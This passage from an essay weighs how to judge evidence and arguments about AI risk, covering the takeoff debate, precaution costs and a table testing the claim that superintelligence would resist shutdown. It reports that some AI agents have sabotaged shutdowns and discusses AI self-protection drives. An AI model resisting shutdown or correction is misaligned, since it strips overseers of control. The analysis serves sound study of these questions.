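Achinstein would judge a speculation by what the speculator knows and is trying to achieve, but Schindler fairly complains that he never explains the standards. Achinstein's account of evidence is more useful for arguments about AI. He counts a fact as evidence for a claim only if it makes the claim more probable and there is more likely than not an explanatory link between the two. On a common view, any increase in probability is enough.

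Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hacking incidents of 2026 raised someone's estimate of the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity from 4% to 8%. On the common view, the incidents are quite strong evidence for this claim, since they doubled the estimate. On Achinstein's view, they are not evidence, because the claim is still probably false. So two people may agree on the probability even though one says there is no evidence for such a risk and the other says the evidence is mounting.

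Haufe (2019), in *Speculation*, objects to another part of the book. In 1855 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described magnetic fields using the mathematics of an incompressible fluid, and warned readers that the fluid was purely imaginary. Achinstein counts this as a speculation that isn't meant to be true. Haufe thinks asking for evidence of the fluid is like asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. The perfect optimiser in thought experiments about AI can be a useful fiction of the same kind. It needs evidence only when somebody says a real system will behave like one.

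Jacob Steinhardt's advice would help separate fiction from forecasts. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, he hoped for a community of researchers who clearly state the assumptions of their thought experiments, explain the consequences in detail and, ideally, connect them to present research. *Anchor Weights for ML* gives the weights he would assign to different guides to future AI: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems such as ecosystems and economies, and 2 for thought experiments. He considers it indefensible to weight current systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse.

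A commenter answered that the right weights depend on the question, which seems correct. Current systems are a good guide to how often next year's models will cheat, but they are little help in judging whether physics permits a mind far more capable than von Neumann's.

### Six questions

Most of this advice fits into six questions that a reader can ask about any claim of this sort:

1. Does a test fix the key term? If the author can decide afterwards what counts as superintelligence, nobody can show that the claim is false.
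2. Has the author marked each premise as observed, extrapolated or assumed? Otherwise a guess about an AI's goals can look as solid as a measured doubling time.
3. Is there a mechanism, meaning a series of steps by which the premises would produce the outcome?
4. Does the claim forbid anything that people could see before the end state?
5. Does the conclusion survive changes to the assumptions? If one small change reverses it, the argument depends on that assumption and needs evidence for it.
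6. Would the author apply the same standard to the opposite claim? Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking that it seems equally convincing.

Many well-known arguments do badly on the first and third. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks much of the classic case for AI risk relies on vague ideas such as "optimisation power" and on toy examples. Its scenarios also often involve a huge jump in one system's abilities, which he sees no clear reason to expect.

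An argument can do well on all six questions and still be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues think the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time. The organisers were leading experts who had divided the problem into parts and could point to earlier successes. They expected significant progress in one summer on problems that took decades. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to computing, compared AI research to alchemy in a very rude paper and turned out to be right about many of the difficulties. The questions can show what an argument lacks, but not which argument is right. Nguyen similarly says that clear concepts make disagreements more precise without ending them.

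### Must a theory of the far future predict anything sooner?

The most disputed of the six requirements is that a claim must rule out something observable in advance. Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes, both AI safety researchers, argued about it online in 2023 while discussing "takeoff", the point at which AI makes the economy grow explosively. If takeoff is slow, AI will already be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, whereas if it is fast, AI will have had much less effect beforehand. Christiano guessed that supporters of fast takeoff would expect it to begin when AI was earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year.

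That range covers six factors of ten. Suppose that, on the fast view, an explosion is equally likely to begin in any of them. By the time AI earns $1 billion a year, two of the six have passed. Getting that far without an explosion had a four-in-six chance on the fast view and was almost certain on the slow view, so the evidence favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2. At $100 billion it would favour slow takeoff by 3 to 1.

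Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, and the world economy is not doubling every year. By Christiano's method, this evidence favours slow takeoff by at least 2.7 to 1, so someone who started at even odds would now give slow takeoff a probability of about 73%.

Byrnes rejected the calculation. He believed in fast takeoff but didn't think language models were an early form of AGI, so his theory had no bearing on how much they would earn. Plate tectonics has no bearing on that either, and nobody would count this against plate tectonics. He also objected to being given a prediction he had never made. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays, and it would be absurd to treat it as predicting a half-life anywhere from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, then count the measured value against the law.

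Christiano replied that AI revenue is more closely connected to takeoff than to plate tectonics. He argued that if ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, then takeoff was slow, whatever AGI does later. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect the effects of ordinary AI to stop growing at some point, and he asked where. Byrnes thought $1 billion was too low a threshold to prove anything, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry and machines had been doing some of it, badly, since the 1990s.

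Christiano was right that a claim about takeoff puts some limit on what happens first. Plate tectonics actually supports his case, because it has consequences that people can check now. It implies that Europe and North America are moving apart by a couple of centimetres a year, and satellite measurements confirm this. But Byrnes was right that critics shouldn't make up the prediction they test. Christiano himself came up with the even spread over six factors of ten, and nothing so far counts against someone who had always expected takeoff to begin above $1 trillion.

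Christiano also admitted that no evidence of this kind could favour the fast view. If Alice thinks the world will end on a particular date and Bob thinks it could end at any time before then, every day that passes without the world ending counts against Bob. A theory of sudden change can therefore look worse and worse until the day it comes true. This is a real weakness of the fourth question, since a claim can fail it without being false. But if a claim rules out nothing in advance, people can't discover a mistake in time to act on it. Waiting centuries to test atomic theory was acceptable because very little depended on it in the meantime.

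Byrnes eventually predicted that systems based on language models would level off at mainly assisting clever people, without replacing them, though he stressed that he might be wrong. That prediction has already fared badly in mathematics, where AI agents have solved famous problems largely by themselves.

### Acting on thin evidence

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He concluded that people should give little weight to any particular story of extinction and go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander pointed out that if astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching the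 Earth, nobody would be reassured by the fact that we knew nothing about the aliens.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety, but it is no reason to expect disaster either, and we can't derive a probability from it. Someone who treats "extinction" and "no extinction" as equally likely gets a 50% chance of extinction, while someone who lists ten outcomes, including extinction, and treats them as equally likely gets 10%.

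Cowen later asked why people who feared extinction had not produced a formal model, as climate scientists had. The request was reasonable, because building a formal model requires writing down the premises. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had partly done this in 2021, with an argument in six steps. He gave each step a probability, and together they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He gave a probability of 40% to the step that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people still wanted to use. A critic who thinks it should be 20% can halve the final figure. But a formal model is only as reliable as its inputs, as the Bio Anchors forecast showed. Cowen also had no formal model for his own expectation that things would turn out well.

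Unlike Alexander, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He considers the claim very ambitious and finds that its leading defenders haven't given enough support for the growth it requires. Armstrong and colleagues, however, note that critics have often proposed easy ways to make a dangerous AI harmless, and that supporters of the warnings have found a flaw every time. That is some reason to take the warnings seriously, though the people who found the flaws weren't neutral.

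How much evidence people need also depends on what they want to do with it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, argues that we lose very little by starting work early if the dangers are easy to avoid, whereas we lose a lot by starting late if they are difficult but manageable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise argues that the danger is worth studying even if the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is only a few per cent.

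This is a good argument for precautions with small downsides and a weaker one for those with large downsides. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units and a precaution would halve the chance of it. If the precaution itself causes a loss of 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%. If it causes a loss of 30, perhaps because it delays new medicines, the chance has to be above 60%. So a person who puts the risk at 10% can consistently support more safety research and oppose a long ban.

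Governments face the same problem when they write laws. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on evidence and that governments should help produce it. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release and publish more about safety, and to protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticised demands for evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They warned that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco companies insisted the science was unsettled. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof gives them a reason not to look for it.

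The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, most of which would also generate evidence, such as requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents. The remaining disagreement is about what to do while that evidence is being gathered. Rules that produce information usually impose little burden, so even quite weak evidence can justify them, while a ban needs much more evidence.

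Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

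To its credit, Anthropic said clearly that the premise was extrapolated. The rule also makes sense if precautions take months to prepare, because a company that waited to observe the speed-up would start too late. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. METR had published an assessment of Anthropic's progress five days earlier, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A company selling shares also has a reason to tell investors that progress will be fast, though it can get into legal trouble for misleading them. If Anthropic gave a figure and a date for the speed-up it expects, people could at least check later whether it was right.

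### Two claims put to the questions

Believers and sceptics both make claims that sound firmer than they are. Here is how one from each side does:

| Question | "A superintelligence would resist being switched off" | "Superintelligence can never exist" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a test fix the key term? | Partly. Testers can see whether a system blocks a shutdown, but no agreed test identifies a superintelligence. | No. Defenders can say of any machine that it isn't a real superintelligence. |
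| Has the author marked the premises? | Rarely. Most versions assume a lasting goal without saying so. | Rarely. Most versions assume that people are near the limit of ability. |
| Is there a mechanism? | Yes. A system that is off can't finish its task. | For a few tasks, such as forecasting chance events, but not for most fields. |
| Does it forbid anything sooner? | Yes, if the author applies it to weaker AI agents too. | Not unless the author says where AI will stop improving. |
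| Does it survive changes to the assumptions? | "Could resist" does. "Would resist" doesn't. | No. Most versions fail under Bostrom's definition. |
| Would the author apply the same standard to the opposite claim? | Not if resistance counts as proof and obedience counts as deception. | Not if believers have to prove that it will exist and sceptics needn't prove that it can't. |

Armstrong and colleagues' analysis of Omohundro's paper on AI drives shows why it matters whether a claim is about what an AI could do or what it would do. They think Omohundro strongly supports the claim that an AI could come to protect itself and gather resources, but the claim that it very probably would needs further assumptions. People are a possible counterexample, because many of them turn down power or never try to become more rational. If an AI could have any motive that a person can have, Omohundro's supporters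 need to explain why it wouldn't have the motives of these people.

Another assumption is that an AI would turn itself into a consistent optimiser. The usual reason given is that inconsistent agents lose money. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay £1 for each swap it likes. A trader can sell it three swaps, leaving it with its original drink and £3 less, and then repeat the cycle. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that people have inconsistent preferences and rarely get cheated like this repeatedly. An AI that stopped after losing £3 would have little reason to rebuild its own mind, and might even avoid doing so in case it lost something it valued.

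Some AI agents have sabotaged a shutdown, which supports the claim that future AI could resist being shut down. This doesn't establish that it would, because other agents ended their own runs to help the group. Someone who believes that future AI would resist could make a better claim, that as AI agents become more capable, they will more often try to prevent a shutdown that interrupts a long task, unless their developers train them not to. This claim is better because researchers could test it within a year or two, and it might turn out to be false.

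A claim that something can never exist can be well grounded. "A perpetual motion machine can never exist" does well on all six questions, because people would recognise such a machine and the law of conservation of energy rules it out. The sceptic's claim about superintelligence is weak because no comparable law supports it. Lucas's and Edmonds's theorems are the natural candidates, but they do not rule out a machine that outperforms people in every field people care about.

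A sceptic can supply a mechanism by arguing that people already perform close to the best possible level in most serious fields. This implies that AI won't far surpass the best people in those fields, and the recent results in mathematics count against it. A sceptic who treats mathematics as a special case should name the fields where checking results is slow and difficult, and make a prediction about them, for example that no AI will clearly outperform experienced professionals at diplomacy or medical research before 2040. Such a prediction wouldn't show that superintelligence is impossible, but people could test it.
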